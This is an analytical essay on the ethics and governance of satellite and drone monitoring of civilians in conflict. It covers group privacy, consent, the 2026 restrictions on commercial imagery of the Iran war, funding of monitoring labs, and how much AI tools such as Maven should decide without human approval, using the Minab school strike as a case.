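Data protection rules are strictest about records of individuals, which endanger fewer people than records of groups. *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* traces this to an assumption in European law that protecting each member of a group automatically protects the group. The paper predates the EU's current data protection regulation, but that regulation still focuses on individuals.

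Raymond proposed the term "demographically identifiable information" for what the rules leave out. It covers any data that, alone or in combination, lets someone classify, locate or track people by characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, age, health or occupation, whether or not anyone knows their names. His team at the Satellite Sentinel Project had worked out the locations, movements and size of civilian groups largely without personal data in the usual sense.

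The map, schedule and health survey that together exposed a minority's food queue would count. In Raymond's own hypothetical example, an armed group finds former child soldiers by combining a map of camps with an aid group's blog post, even though neither publisher has broken a rule about personal data or consent.

Aid organisations have accepted some of this thinking. The Red Cross's 2013 standards for protection work described aggregated information, such as trend analysis, as less sensitive. Marelli now warns that data from drones tracking displaced people could endanger them even if nobody could identify an individual. UNICEF (2020) has taken up Raymond's idea under the broader heading of "group data".

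#### Who would speak for the group?

A legal right to group privacy might help, but it is hard to say who would exercise it. Lanah Kammourieh and colleagues, writing in the same book as Raymond (*Group Privacy*, edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017), point out that such a right would work only for groups that can go to court. A trade union can, but the 300 people in the valley probably can't, and their elders may not speak for the women or for a minority among them. Software can also group people without their knowledge, for example by picking out all households within a day's walk of a certain road.

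A government might also claim to speak for the group, and a right that a state could exercise for its people would protect some perpetrators. Sudan's government, for example, would surely have been willing to object to satellite images of Darfur in the name of its citizens' privacy.

Kammourieh and colleagues put more hope in limiting what organisations may do with data about vulnerable groups, and in penalties for misuse. That seems right for satellites, since nobody can stop every company and army from collecting data. But it requires a regulator with power over whoever uses the data, and no regulator has that power over a militia.

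Raymond puts the burden on the watchers. Under a principle he calls "Touch me not!", an organisation should stop a project if it can't determine the potential harm to a basic level of certainty. This would seem to prohibit most monitoring of wars, including his own, since he says the effects of this kind of work on communities are largely unknown and often can't be measured. Yet he also writes that opting out of the new technology is not a responsible choice. A workable version might apply the rule to each release instead of the whole project, so that a lab could keep collecting images but would have to withhold any whose dangers it couldn't assess.

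### What people under drones have told researchers

Few researchers have asked the people being watched from above for their views. ICRC (2021) notes that research on how the public sees civilian drones is limited and comes mostly from Western countries.

The broadest attempt to ask residents about drones seems to be a set of informal surveys that Navanti, a private research company, conducted in Africa and the Middle East in the spring of 2017. *Residents in East Africa leery toward drones* covers three Somali cities and Lamu, in Kenya. People there saw that drones might improve security and have non-military uses, but resented them because of airstrikes. *Residents of Lake Chad Basin supportive of drones against Boko Haram* reports fairly positive views in two Nigerian cities and one Cameroonian city, in a region where the army was fighting the armed group Boko Haram. Residents associated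 drones with the military campaign, but also with film-makers and aid groups.

Syrians' views of drones depended on who was flying them. Navanti's *Residents in Syria Favor Coalition Drones, Fear ISIS and Regime Drones* covers four cities, including Raqqa, which the Islamic State (ISIS) still held at the time. Some people approved of drones that targeted ISIS and some hoped drones would deliver aid, while others feared drones flown by ISIS or the government.

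Informal surveys can't measure what share of a city holds a view. Anyone in Raqqa who praised the American-led coalition to a stranger was risking their life, so the people who answered may have been unusual, and they may not have told the truth. But the basic finding, that people judge a drone by its owner, is plausible. From the ground, they usually can't tell who owns it.

Research on civilian drones covers fewer places in more depth. For WeRobotics' *Witchcraft and Explosions*, a researcher shadowed drone teams in Zanzibar and in Kasungu, Malawi, and interviewed residents, some of them where drones were flying. Asking people about a drone they have just seen is better than asking about drones in general. Residents could also suggest other uses for drones. But WeRobotics is a drone organisation, and residents may have been polite about its work because they were talking to its guest. ICTworks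 (2016) describes a study of citizens' and officials' views in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. None of these three places was at war, so the findings are weak evidence of what people in Darfur would accept.

Aid workers are easier to survey than the people being watched. In 2016 the Swiss Foundation for Mine Action (FSD) found that 60% of respondents had positive views of drones in humanitarian work and 22% had negative or very negative views, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Whimper Not Bang of Humanitarian Drones*. Only about one respondent in ten had used drones in a humanitarian setting, and the FSD warned that its sample was limited. Aid workers' opinions also can't stand in for those of the people being watched.

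All of these studies are about drones. Asking people about satellites is harder, because many may not know that anyone can buy a picture of their yard.

#### Letting residents make the map

Some projects give residents a part in the work. In Uganda, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team trained people in refugee settlement areas to record water points on their phones. They worked over satellite images on which community members had traced the infrastructure. Politzer (2021), in *Why we need to think about ethics when using satellite data*, reports that they mapped every source, working or not, and found that many households drew water from places that weren't on any official list. The teams also mapped toilets to see which sources a flood might contaminate.

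The residents knew what they were recording and why, and they could correct it later, which is much closer to real consent than anything a satellite analyst can offer. The praise comes mainly from the organisation's former country manager, so an outside evaluation would be useful. The map was also public, which made sense in Uganda, but in Darfur a public map of where families fetch water each morning would help a militia target them. Residents can help make a map without it being public.

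### Would people under siege want to be seen?

The best argument for watching people without their consent is that some of them can't be asked. Organisations turn to satellites because they can't reach people on the ground, so they use them most where asking for consent is impossible, a problem Raymond calls the "Consent Paradox". A rule requiring consent would allow them to photograph peaceful suburbs but not a massacre, which would help a besieging army. Most people starving under siege would surely want the world to know.

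Doctors act on similar reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient. They presume that she would agree, and few people think they should let her die because she cannot consent. But this presumption is justified only under certain conditions, and monitoring meets some of them better than others.

The operation has to offer a reasonable chance of helping. At El Fasher, the reports may have helped to document the crimes, but they didn't bring rescue. If Grant Gordon is right that violence increased in the 12 villages that Amnesty watched in Darfur, some people there would have had good reason to refuse. People who say they want to be seen usually mean that they want help, and a lab can promise to watch them but not that help will come.

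Treating a patient without consent also requires that the patient be unable to answer. This was only partly true of the people living through the 18-month siege, because the Yale lab was receiving reports from people in the area. A few dozen people can't consent for a city, but they can warn analysts that a certain street is full of families in hiding. *The Signal Code* (Greenwood, Howarth and colleagues) calls this kind of consultation "informed participation" and says aid organisations must always try to achieve it, even where individual consent doesn't apply.

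A doctor who treats an unconscious patient asks her what she wants when she wakes up. Similarly, survivors who reach a camp can say whether they want images of their street published or used in court. *Grounding the view from nowhere* (Walker, 2021) includes photographs of Rohingya witnesses using satellite images to point out key places in their testimony. Analysts could ask such witnesses about the images as well as the events.

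Presuming that a patient who can't be asked wants surgery doesn't permit the hospital to do anything else to her. Presuming that people under siege want to be seen has similar limits. If 99% of a besieged city wanted detailed images published, the other 1% might be the people hiding in a cellar that the images would reveal, and they would carry almost all of the risk. This seems to me the decisive objection to treating the majority's wishes as permission for everything. The presumption is strong enough to justify collecting images and briefing people who might help, but not publishing the location of everyone in the images, selling the images on, or keeping them for an unrelated purpose.

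### The rules, and who enforces them

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty ratified by 173 states, forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. Kannegieter notes that judges at the International Criminal Court have accepted such interference only when it is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Kannegieter suggests that rights groups could meet this standard by describing images instead of publishing them, and that judges could first review images in private. But the covenant binds states, not universities or satellite companies.

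Space law offers even less protection. Notley and Webb-Gannon (2016) point out that satellites photograph people without their permission or input, and that the space treaties are too old and vague to protect privacy. UN principles from 1986 give a country access to satellite data about its own territory on reasonable terms. In a civil war, that right belongs to the government, which may be bombing the villages being photographed.

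Organisations have tried to fill the gap with their own rules. The table compares three of these sets of rules with the EU's AI Act. The Berkeley Protocol is a guide to digital investigations from the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office. OCHA is the UN's humanitarian coordination office.

| Rules | Whom they bind | What they require | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
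| Signal Code (2017) | Nobody, unless an organisation adopts it | Respect for five rights: to information, protection, privacy, control over one's data, and redress | Nobody |
| Berkeley Protocol (2020) | Nobody; it guides investigators who use publicly available material, including images anyone can buy | Collecting no more than necessary, assessing risks to people, preserving and verifying evidence | Nobody directly, though a court may distrust careless work |
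| OCHA's data responsibility guidelines (2021) | OCHA's own staff | Assessing risks in advance, classifying data by sensitivity, agreeing rules for sharing | OCHA's managers |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies and authorities that supply or use AI in the EU, and some outside it | Risk management, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses | National authorities, and the EU's own data protection supervisor for bodies such as Frontex |

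The Signal Code offers the most to the people watched. They could find out who holds data about them, have errors corrected and seek redress for harm, but the code doesn't name anyone to whom they could complain. Greenwood and colleagues meant it to start a debate that would lead to obligations and then to technical standards. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Signal Code: Ethical Obligations for Humanitarian Information Activities* later set out obligations, but it too is only guidance.

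The Berkeley Protocol mainly covers producing evidence that will stand up in court. It fits an investigation of a burned village better than daily monitoring of villages that nobody has attacked yet, and it gives the people in the images no way to object.

OCHA's guidelines come closest to covering the village, because they treat data without names as potentially sensitive, depending on the context. A clinic's location, for example, may be harmless after an earthquake but dangerous in a war. But the guidelines don't bind the satellite company that took the picture or the university that published it.

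#### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act is the only one of the four backed by fines, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers an army's targeting software but not software that the army shares with a border force, because that software is no longer used exclusively for military purposes.

The Act's list of high-risk uses in migration, asylum and border control includes software that assesses the risk a traveller poses, helps officials decide asylum claims, or detects, recognises or identifies people. A camera system that spots people near a border fence would probably count. Software that forecasts arrivals in a region or counts tents probably wouldn't, because it doesn't assess or pick out individuals. The Act therefore leaves much the same gap as data protection law. Authorities register high-risk migration systems in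 a part of the EU database that the public can't see, which would make it hard for a refugee to challenge one.

The duties for these high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on them will need to check the amended text for the date. Even on the original timetable, public authorities had until August 2030 to make most systems already in use comply, so the cameras in the Greek camps could have run for years before the Act required anything of the ministry. The ministry was fined under data protection law.

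#### Why nobody can sue the UN

No regulator could have fined a UN agency for the same failings. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives immunity. Relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica sued the UN in the Netherlands for failing to protect the men. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the UN was immune, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld that outcome the next year. A Rohingya refugee whose details reached Myanmar would have even less chance of successfully suing UNHCR.

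There is a good reason for UNHCR's immunity. Without it, a host government could use its courts to make the agency hand over a database of refugees, and some governments would certainly try. Abolishing the immunity would let refugees sue, but it would also expose them to this risk.

But the same convention requires the UN to provide some other way of settling private disputes. An independent panel that could hear complaints about data and order corrections and compensation would give refugees a remedy without opening the files to any government's courts.

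## Who decides what is collected, shown and withheld?

In April 2026 the US government asked one of the main suppliers of satellite images, without ordering it, to stop showing its customers most of the Middle East, and the company agreed. Much of the power over monitoring is informal in this way. A satellite's owner, the government that licenses it, its biggest customers, the analysts and whoever pays the analysts can each keep an image from the public. The people in the image can't block or secure its release.

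### What the law allows

An American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to operate an imaging satellite. The licence lets the government order the company to withhold images for reasons of national security, a power known as shutter control. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, explains why such an order would be hard to fight in court. A newspaper can invoke the First Amendment if the government forbids it to print a picture, but a shutter-control order goes to the satellite company, so the newspaper never gets the picture.

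As of May 2026, the US government had never formally used its legal power to restrict commercial satellite images. It came close in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, when the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Tracking human rights violations with no certain access to satellite data* (2024) notes that this cost millions of dollars, although the government already had the power to restrict the images. Buying them was simpler because it avoided the risk of a lawsuit. Hundreds of imaging satellites are now in orbit, so buying all the images of a war would be much harder.

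New rules in 2020 narrowed the government's formal power. In them, the government acknowledged that foreign satellites can produce much of the same data, and promised that any restriction would cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. An open-ended order covering the whole Middle East would be hard to reconcile with that promise. A voluntary arrangement doesn't have to meet those conditions, which may be one reason the government preferred to ask.

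Other countries have similar powers. Canada can suspend or cancel a satellite operator's licence if its work is "injurious to … Canada's conduct of international relations", which is a much looser test than a threat to soldiers' lives.

#### The limit on images of Israel

The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, is the only limit in US law that protects a particular country, according to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website. It bars American companies from collecting or releasing images of Israel sharper than those available from other commercial sources. Regulators long set the limit at 2 metres per pixel and have since eased it to 40 centimetres. A car that covered about two pixels under the old limit covers about 50 under the new one. Regulators have also applied the limit to the West Bank and Gaza.

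The limit still affects the sharpest images. Vantor has to reduce the resolution of its 30-centimetre images to 40 centimetres, which removes about 44% of the pixels, while Planet's half-metre images already comply. Some companies may degrade images more than the law requires. The Ploughshares Monitor reports that Micah Farfour, Amnesty International's adviser on satellite images, was concerned that companies and popular platforms had done this to images of key areas in Israel.

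This law limits what foreign investigators can see of the Israeli army's actions in Gaza. It doesn't limit what the army can see of residents, because the army has its own drones and satellites. Gaza's residents had no part in the decision.

### Why asking is usually enough

Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to study wars, points out in Ballinger and Toombs' *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (2026) that the US government is the biggest customer of the American satellite companies. Planet built its reputation on civilian and humanitarian work, but CJR reports that defence and intelligence is now its fastest-growing business, up more than 50% last year.

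A company can have a commercial reason to agree when a government asks it to withhold images. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of its revenue comes from that government and 3% from journalists and charities. If refusing carries a 10% chance of losing half of the government's business, the expected loss is 2% of revenue. If agreeing drives away a tenth of the business from journalists and charities, the loss is 0.3%. The company can do this calculation itself, so the government doesn't have to threaten it. An expert quoted in BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* said commercial incentives drive such "voluntary compliance".

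Money may not be the only motive. Staff at an American company may sincerely want to protect American soldiers, and a pilot's family would probably expect them to. But outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made out of conscience or to keep a contract, because customers get the same email either way.

### How the images of the Iran war disappeared

In the first days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, commercial satellite images remained available as usual, and some embarrassed the US government. On 2 March CNN showed a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. Investigators used satellite images and videos to conclude that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit the school in Minab. President Trump denied this, but a US military investigation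 later reached the same conclusion, according to news reports cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) reports that on 6 March the satellite firm Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, a researcher found the same day that pictures of the Iranian coast were no longer available, though they had been a day earlier.

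Planet then told customers on 9 March that it was extending the delay to 14 days and widening it to cover all of Iran, nearby allied bases and "existing conflict zones", according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. It said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government but did not say whether the government had asked for the change, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026).

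Vantor already had its own restrictions. It had long refused to distribute images of American or allied bases, and Hvylya, citing *The Economist*, reports that it had also restricted images of Ukraine taken since 2022. During conflicts, it may limit who can order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces are operating or that their adversaries are attacking. Vantor said it decided this independently and that no government required it.

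*Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the complete block came on 4 April, when Planet told customers it would withhold images of the conflict region until the war ended. Planet's email said that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same voluntarily, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Officials may have seen no need to ask Vantor because it was already limiting access. If so, Planet's email overstated how many companies had been asked.

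Planet also made the block retroactive to 9 March. Under the 14-day delay, customers could already see images taken up to about 21 March, so the new policy withdrew nearly two weeks of pictures. Anyone buying for Iran had already had the chance to download them, so withdrawing them did little to protect soldiers, but it made it harder for investigators to go back and check what had happened.

BBC journalists with access to Planet's portal found that the block also seemed to extend beyond Iran and the Gulf to most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. Planet had previously delayed its images of Gaza by 30 days during the war there, but had kept up extensive coverage. Nathaniel Raymond of the Yale lab told CJR that such limits were "business as usual", and that the difference was that the public now knew about them.

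### Did the restrictions keep images from Iran?

The government feared that Iran might use commercial images to find and hit American forces. The fear is reasonable, because fresh pictures can show where aircraft are parked and which of them a strike missed. Iran reportedly used images from a Chinese company to choose targets among American bases.

There is less reason to think Iran needed American companies. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US supplier, and Iran had its own sources, including a satellite it acquired in 2024 that a Chinese company had built and launched. On 8 May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. If the accusation is right, Iran was still getting images two months after Planet's first delay.

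Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, says that after American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places (Militarnyi, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery*, 2026). An army can switch suppliers more easily than a charity can. American organisations probably can't buy from a Chinese firm under US sanctions, and investigators may distrust its pictures anyway.

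Journalists and aid groups had some alternatives. For example, they bought images from Airbus in France for a few hundred dollars each. But investigators buying single images have to know where to look, whereas Planet's daily coverage let people find attacks that nobody had reported. At $300 an image, photographing 50 towns every day for a month would cost $450,000.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that adversaries shouldn't get targeting help from commercial images but thought a two-week delay had solved that problem. He guessed that embarrassment explained the indefinite block. He is mostly right about the delay for vehicles and aircraft, which move. His argument is weaker for damage, because an attacker who sees a radar still in ruins after two weeks learns that the strike worked. His guess about the motive is unproven, since no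 official has publicly explained the request. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office declined to answer questions about it.

The limits on satellite imagery are hardest to defend in Gaza and southern Lebanon. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises Ballinger's argument that the limits cover places where American forces are not officially stationed. Planet also said it aimed to protect allied forces, which might justify hiding Israeli troops there. But protecting an army this way gives it some control over the evidence of what it does to the people around it.

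Besides being useful for targeting, images of those areas help to assess harm to civilians, as Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) notes. Free European images can show that a block of buildings in Gaza has been flattened, but identifying the type of building or the weapon usually takes a sharper picture. Abdel-Ghani adds that the limits make it harder to assess what displaced people need and how safe their camps are.

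There is little evidence of how much the block on Planet's images hurt aid work, and nobody seems to have documented a particular aid delivery that went wrong for lack of an image. The damage to investigations is easier to see. Several reporters told CJR about stories they would have done with the images. Benjamin Strick, who investigates using public sources, said the block removed independent evidence in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when official accounts are still in dispute.

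### Checking the enemy's photographs

The *Washington Post* got around the block on one question, how badly Iran had damaged American bases. Iranian state-affiliated media had published satellite images of what they said were successful strikes. A belligerent's pictures of its own victories are normally poor evidence, and the *Tehran Times* had already published a fake picture of a base.

The reporters located 128 of the Iranian images by matching them to real places, then compared 109 of those with pictures from Sentinel-2, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). Sentinel-2 is part of Copernicus, the European Union's free satellite programme, so neither Iran nor the US government controls its pictures. The reporters also overlaid the Iranian images on the latest high-resolution pictures they could get from Planet. The before-and-after comparisons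 suggested that the Iranian images were genuine.

The *Post* counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Ten of the structures were missing from the Iranian images, and the reporters found them in older Planet images.

Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 metres wide, so a hangar 40 metres by 30 covers about 12 of them. If the Iranian picture shows the hangar burnt out, those pixels should change too in the European satellite's image, which a forger who painted in the damage couldn't have altered. This makes the check good at exposing a faked ruin. It is poor at confirming minor damage, because a hole in a small radar might not change any pixel noticeably. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have given them more precision and full confidence.

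The count can't show how accurate Iran's missiles were, because Iran had no reason to publish its misses. The method is also unlikely to help most civilians in a war, because it depends on an attacker who wants the damage seen, and an army that has destroyed a village usually doesn't publish pictures of it.

Free satellite images alone can reveal large-scale destruction. The *New York Times* used images from Copernicus to show how extensively Israel had destroyed towns in southern Lebanon. But free images can't show people. *Se si spengono i satelliti* (Columbro, 2026) cites Joseph Clark of *The Economist*, who says only sharp commercial images can document events such as the massacre at El Fasher and the crowds at aid points in Gaza.

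### What is in force in December 2026

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had quietly rolled back its limits on access to Middle East archives. American military operations against Iran resumed that month, and in late August the headline of Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still named Iran and Gaza. It isn't clear whether Planet had tightened its limits on Iran and Gaza again or had never lifted them.

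By October the restricted areas had "shrunk significantly", according to *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* by Apollo Mapping, which resells satellite images. The company said the zones had also affected orders for some places in Europe and North America. In November Ballinger still described access as partial. On 2 December the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, citing the *New York Times*, reported that companies were limiting access to images of the Middle East.

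The free European images have also been delayed. In July, after a request from US officials, the EU agreed to delay Copernicus images of the Gulf by 24 hours, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026), which cites the EU's official journal. Two weeks later the EU declared the decision null and void. But *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, found that images of those areas were also arriving about a day late.

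The delays to the EU's satellite images of the Middle East began in March, according to AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). After Bellingcat's report, the European Commission admitted to having "restrictive measures" to protect European interests but did not say which areas they covered. Such measures stay secret unless the EU's member governments decide otherwise. The EU therefore cancelled the restriction it had published and explained, but Bellingcat found that images of the Gulf of Oman were still arriving late.

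| Limit | Who set it | Basis | State at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet's limits on the Middle East | Planet, at the US government's request | None in law | Partly lifted; no public map of what remains |
| Vantor's access controls | Vantor | Company policy | No announced end |
| Copernicus delay of about a day | EU | Unpublished measures | In early November, Bellingcat listed the eastern Mediterranean and Israeli coast, the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman |
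| Limit on sharp images of Israel | US Congress and regulators | Kyl-Bingaman amendment | 40 centimetres |

A one-day delay matters less for a destroyed village than for a moving ship, because Sentinel-2 passes over a place only about every five days anyway. The delay also does little to protect a fixed military base.

Formal controls may follow, as the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies, especially those that regularly supply the government. Written rules could be an improvement if they included time limits and published reasons. They could also turn an informal request into a condition of the companies' most important contracts.

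### Ukraine's lost access

Governments that depend on American satellite images can lose access to them. In March 2025 President Trump paused aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and the United States suspended Ukraine's access to an online platform of unclassified satellite images that the US government had bought.

The government didn't need shutter control to suspend Ukraine's access to the images, because it had paid for them and could decide who else saw them. The satellites kept photographing Ukraine, and the companies kept selling images to others. The suspension was temporary, but it came during a war, and Ukraine had no way to appeal.

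In May 2024, Ukraine also announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory because Russia might exploit them. That may well have protected Ukrainian soldiers and towns, but it left outsiders with fewer ways to check what either army had done in Ukraine. There is no sign that anyone consulted residents.

CJR reports that the 2025 suspension increased other governments' interest in having their own satellites. The war with Iran has had a similar effect on the Gulf states, but Kelevitch argues that they have only exchanged dependence on one foreign government for dependence on another. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites that Washington cannot switch off, but it made them in partnership with ICEYE and so depends on Finnish export policy. Saudi Arabia has signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have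 imaging satellites, but it would have to wait for Turkey to point a satellite where the Saudis wanted.

More national satellites would make it harder for any one government to block satellite images of a war, but they would not necessarily help civilians. Gulf authorities detained dozens of people during the war while trying to suppress pictures of Iranian drone attacks, and governments that arrest people over such pictures are unlikely to publish their own satellite images of the attacks.

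### Whoever pays for the analysis

Even when images are available, somebody has to pay people to study them. In 2022 the US State Department set up the Conflict Observatory to collect evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine, using satellite images and other public sources. The Yale lab's early work on Sudan was part of this programme. Raymond said the mission there was to support the talks in Jeddah to end the civil war.

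Supporting peace talks can conflict with warning the public. A mediator needs accurate information about both sides but may not want to publish an accusation that makes one of them leave the talks. The lab first passed its warnings about El Fasher through official US channels, and it gave up State Department funding in January 2024 so that it could warn on its own.

Independence seems to have delayed the lab's work. It published its first independent report on Sudan on 16 April 2024, after finding private donors. Within a week of that report, it identified that the RSF had in February captured an army base at Menawashei, on the main road from Nyala to El Fasher. It is impossible to know whether a lab with uninterrupted funding would have reported this sooner, or whether the State Department would have wanted it to.

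The lab's refusal looked wise a year later, when the Trump administration ended the Conflict Observatory's funding in early 2025. That funding had paid for the Yale lab's search for Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken from occupied areas. Members of Congress feared that the evidence had been lost. The State Department denied this, and the lab received enough short-term money to hand its evidence to Europol, the European police agency. The monitoring of El Fasher no longer depended on Conflict Observatory funding and continued until the city fell.

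Private donors can also leave, and the public usually knows less about their reasons than about a government's. A lab with several funders is less likely to lose all its funding at once. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year and decides independently. A lab with one funder then has a 20% chance of losing all its funding that year, while a lab with three has a 49% chance of losing at least one funder but less than a 1% chance of losing all three.

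Free data also depend on funders. The Trump administration has cut funding for the next Landsat satellite and told NASA to study whether companies could take over the mission. Marx's method for detecting burned villages depended on years of free Landsat images. A commercial operator could charge for such images or, as Planet did, withdraw them.

Common Space hopes its planned humanitarian satellite will avoid both problems. Co-founder Bill Greer told CJR that the group wanted no financial ties to any government, and CJR notes that it will need to be legally based outside US control. That may be difficult, since CJR counts Common Space's contractor, Satellogic, among the American suppliers.

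### What say do the people watched have?

Residents have no formal role in any of these decisions. The table uses the example of a woman in a town that outsiders are watching.

| Decision | Who makes it | Can she see, correct or stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing a satellite | The company's home government | She can read the general rules but has no part in the decision |
| Ordering an image of her town | Any customer the company accepts | No, because companies don't normally publish orders |
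| Withholding images | The company, a government or both | She may hear of it in the news but can't appeal |
| Paying for analysis | Ministries and donors | No |
| Interpreting the images | Analysts | She can write to a lab that she knows about, but it doesn't have to reply |
| Publishing | Analysts, newsrooms and online platforms | She can see the result if she has internet access, and ask for a correction or removal |

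Her best chance is with the analysts, because they need information from the ground and a serious lab wants to know when it has made a mistake. She would still depend on the lab's goodwill. She would also need to learn of the report in time, probably in a foreign language, and have a safe way to send a message.

Iran's government had imposed an internet blackout, which limited what civilians could send out of the country just as satellite images were disappearing, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Iranians had fewer ways to show what had happened to them, because their own government restricted their communications and the satellite images were withheld at the request of a government that was bombing their country.

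Emily Tripp, who directs the conflict monitoring group Airwars, told CJR that people with power increasingly needed to see expensive satellite images before they would believe an account of harm. If she is right, withholding an image also makes witnesses less likely to be believed, because a family that says a strike destroyed its home will have to explain why there is no picture.

When Planet closed its archive, it promised to release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Planet decides which requests qualify. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Planet Labs suspends access to Iran satellite imagery indefinitely at U.S. request* reports that the centre contacted the company in May and received no response, and a displaced family would be unlikely to get one either.

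Companies and the EU could make the system fairer by publishing each restricted area, the reason for restricting it and the date the restriction ends. Publishing the boundaries would reveal little, since BBC and Bellingcat journalists worked out parts of them by checking which images were missing. Companies could also let local organisations ask for an image to be released as evidence, or withheld because it would expose people in hiding, and have someone outside the company review refusals.

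Stopping image collection altogether is much less realistic. The US government could use licences, contracts and sanctions against satellite companies, and it still could not keep Iran from getting pictures of American bases. A village would have to persuade every satellite operator in the world not to photograph it.

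## What should an AI system that watches vulnerable people be allowed to do on its own?

An AI system that watches vulnerable people could reasonably choose where to look and draft an interpretation of what it finds without approval. It shouldn't publish a location, or pass one to an armed force, unless a person with enough time to check the evidence approves. The main exception is warning people in danger, because a warning delayed for approval may come too late. Approval alone isn't enough. People approved the American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, reportedly relying on information that was years out of date.

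### Four tasks and how far software does them

In human rights work, people still mostly choose where to look, but the technology no longer requires them to. In July 2025 NASA described a test in which a small satellite looked ahead along its orbit, analysed the view on board and decided where to point its instrument, all in less than 90 seconds and without human involvement. The satellite was avoiding clouds, but a program could also order a sharp image wherever a heat sensor detects a fire, as UNOSAT's staff did by hand in Kyrgyzstan.

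Ordering a sharp satellite image of the wrong place mostly wastes money and leaves other places unseen. It can also endanger people, because the satellite company may sell the image to somebody else. The sale might expose a hidden camp, though it hardly matters for a town. Software could therefore order images of known settlements freely and ask a person before ordering one of a group that seems to be hiding.

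Interpretation is further along. Programs outline shelters, grade damaged buildings and flag burnt villages, but they make errors at the rates shown in earlier tests. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software for the American military, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures may badly understate what Maven can do now. Camouflage is harder to overcome, and one Ukrainian drone maker said that automatic targeting caught less than half of the targets because of it. A wrong interpretation does little damage while it remains a draft, but it becomes dangerous once another program or a tired person treats it as fact.

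NASA already emails fire detections to subscribers without anyone checking them, while at Frontex and the Yale lab people decide who hears about a finding. An alert's content matters more than who sends it. A militia learns little from an email about one hot pixel 375 metres wide, but a message that 200 people are hiding in a particular gorge could get them killed.

Software has acted most independently in issuing warnings. In Syria, Sentry predicted where a plane would arrive and set off sirens. A false alarm sent people to the cellar needlessly and perhaps made them trust the next alarm less. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for strikes. Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes, but people still approve each strike. Ukrainian drone companies also leave the last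 step to a person because they consider the risk to civilians too high.

### The school at Minab

The Minab strike is the best-documented recent case of surveillance leading to action against the wrong people. It happened on the first day of the Iran war, when Maven helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media have reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults.

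The school in Minab stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had since divided it from the base, and that it had a playground and sports markings. These details come from *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

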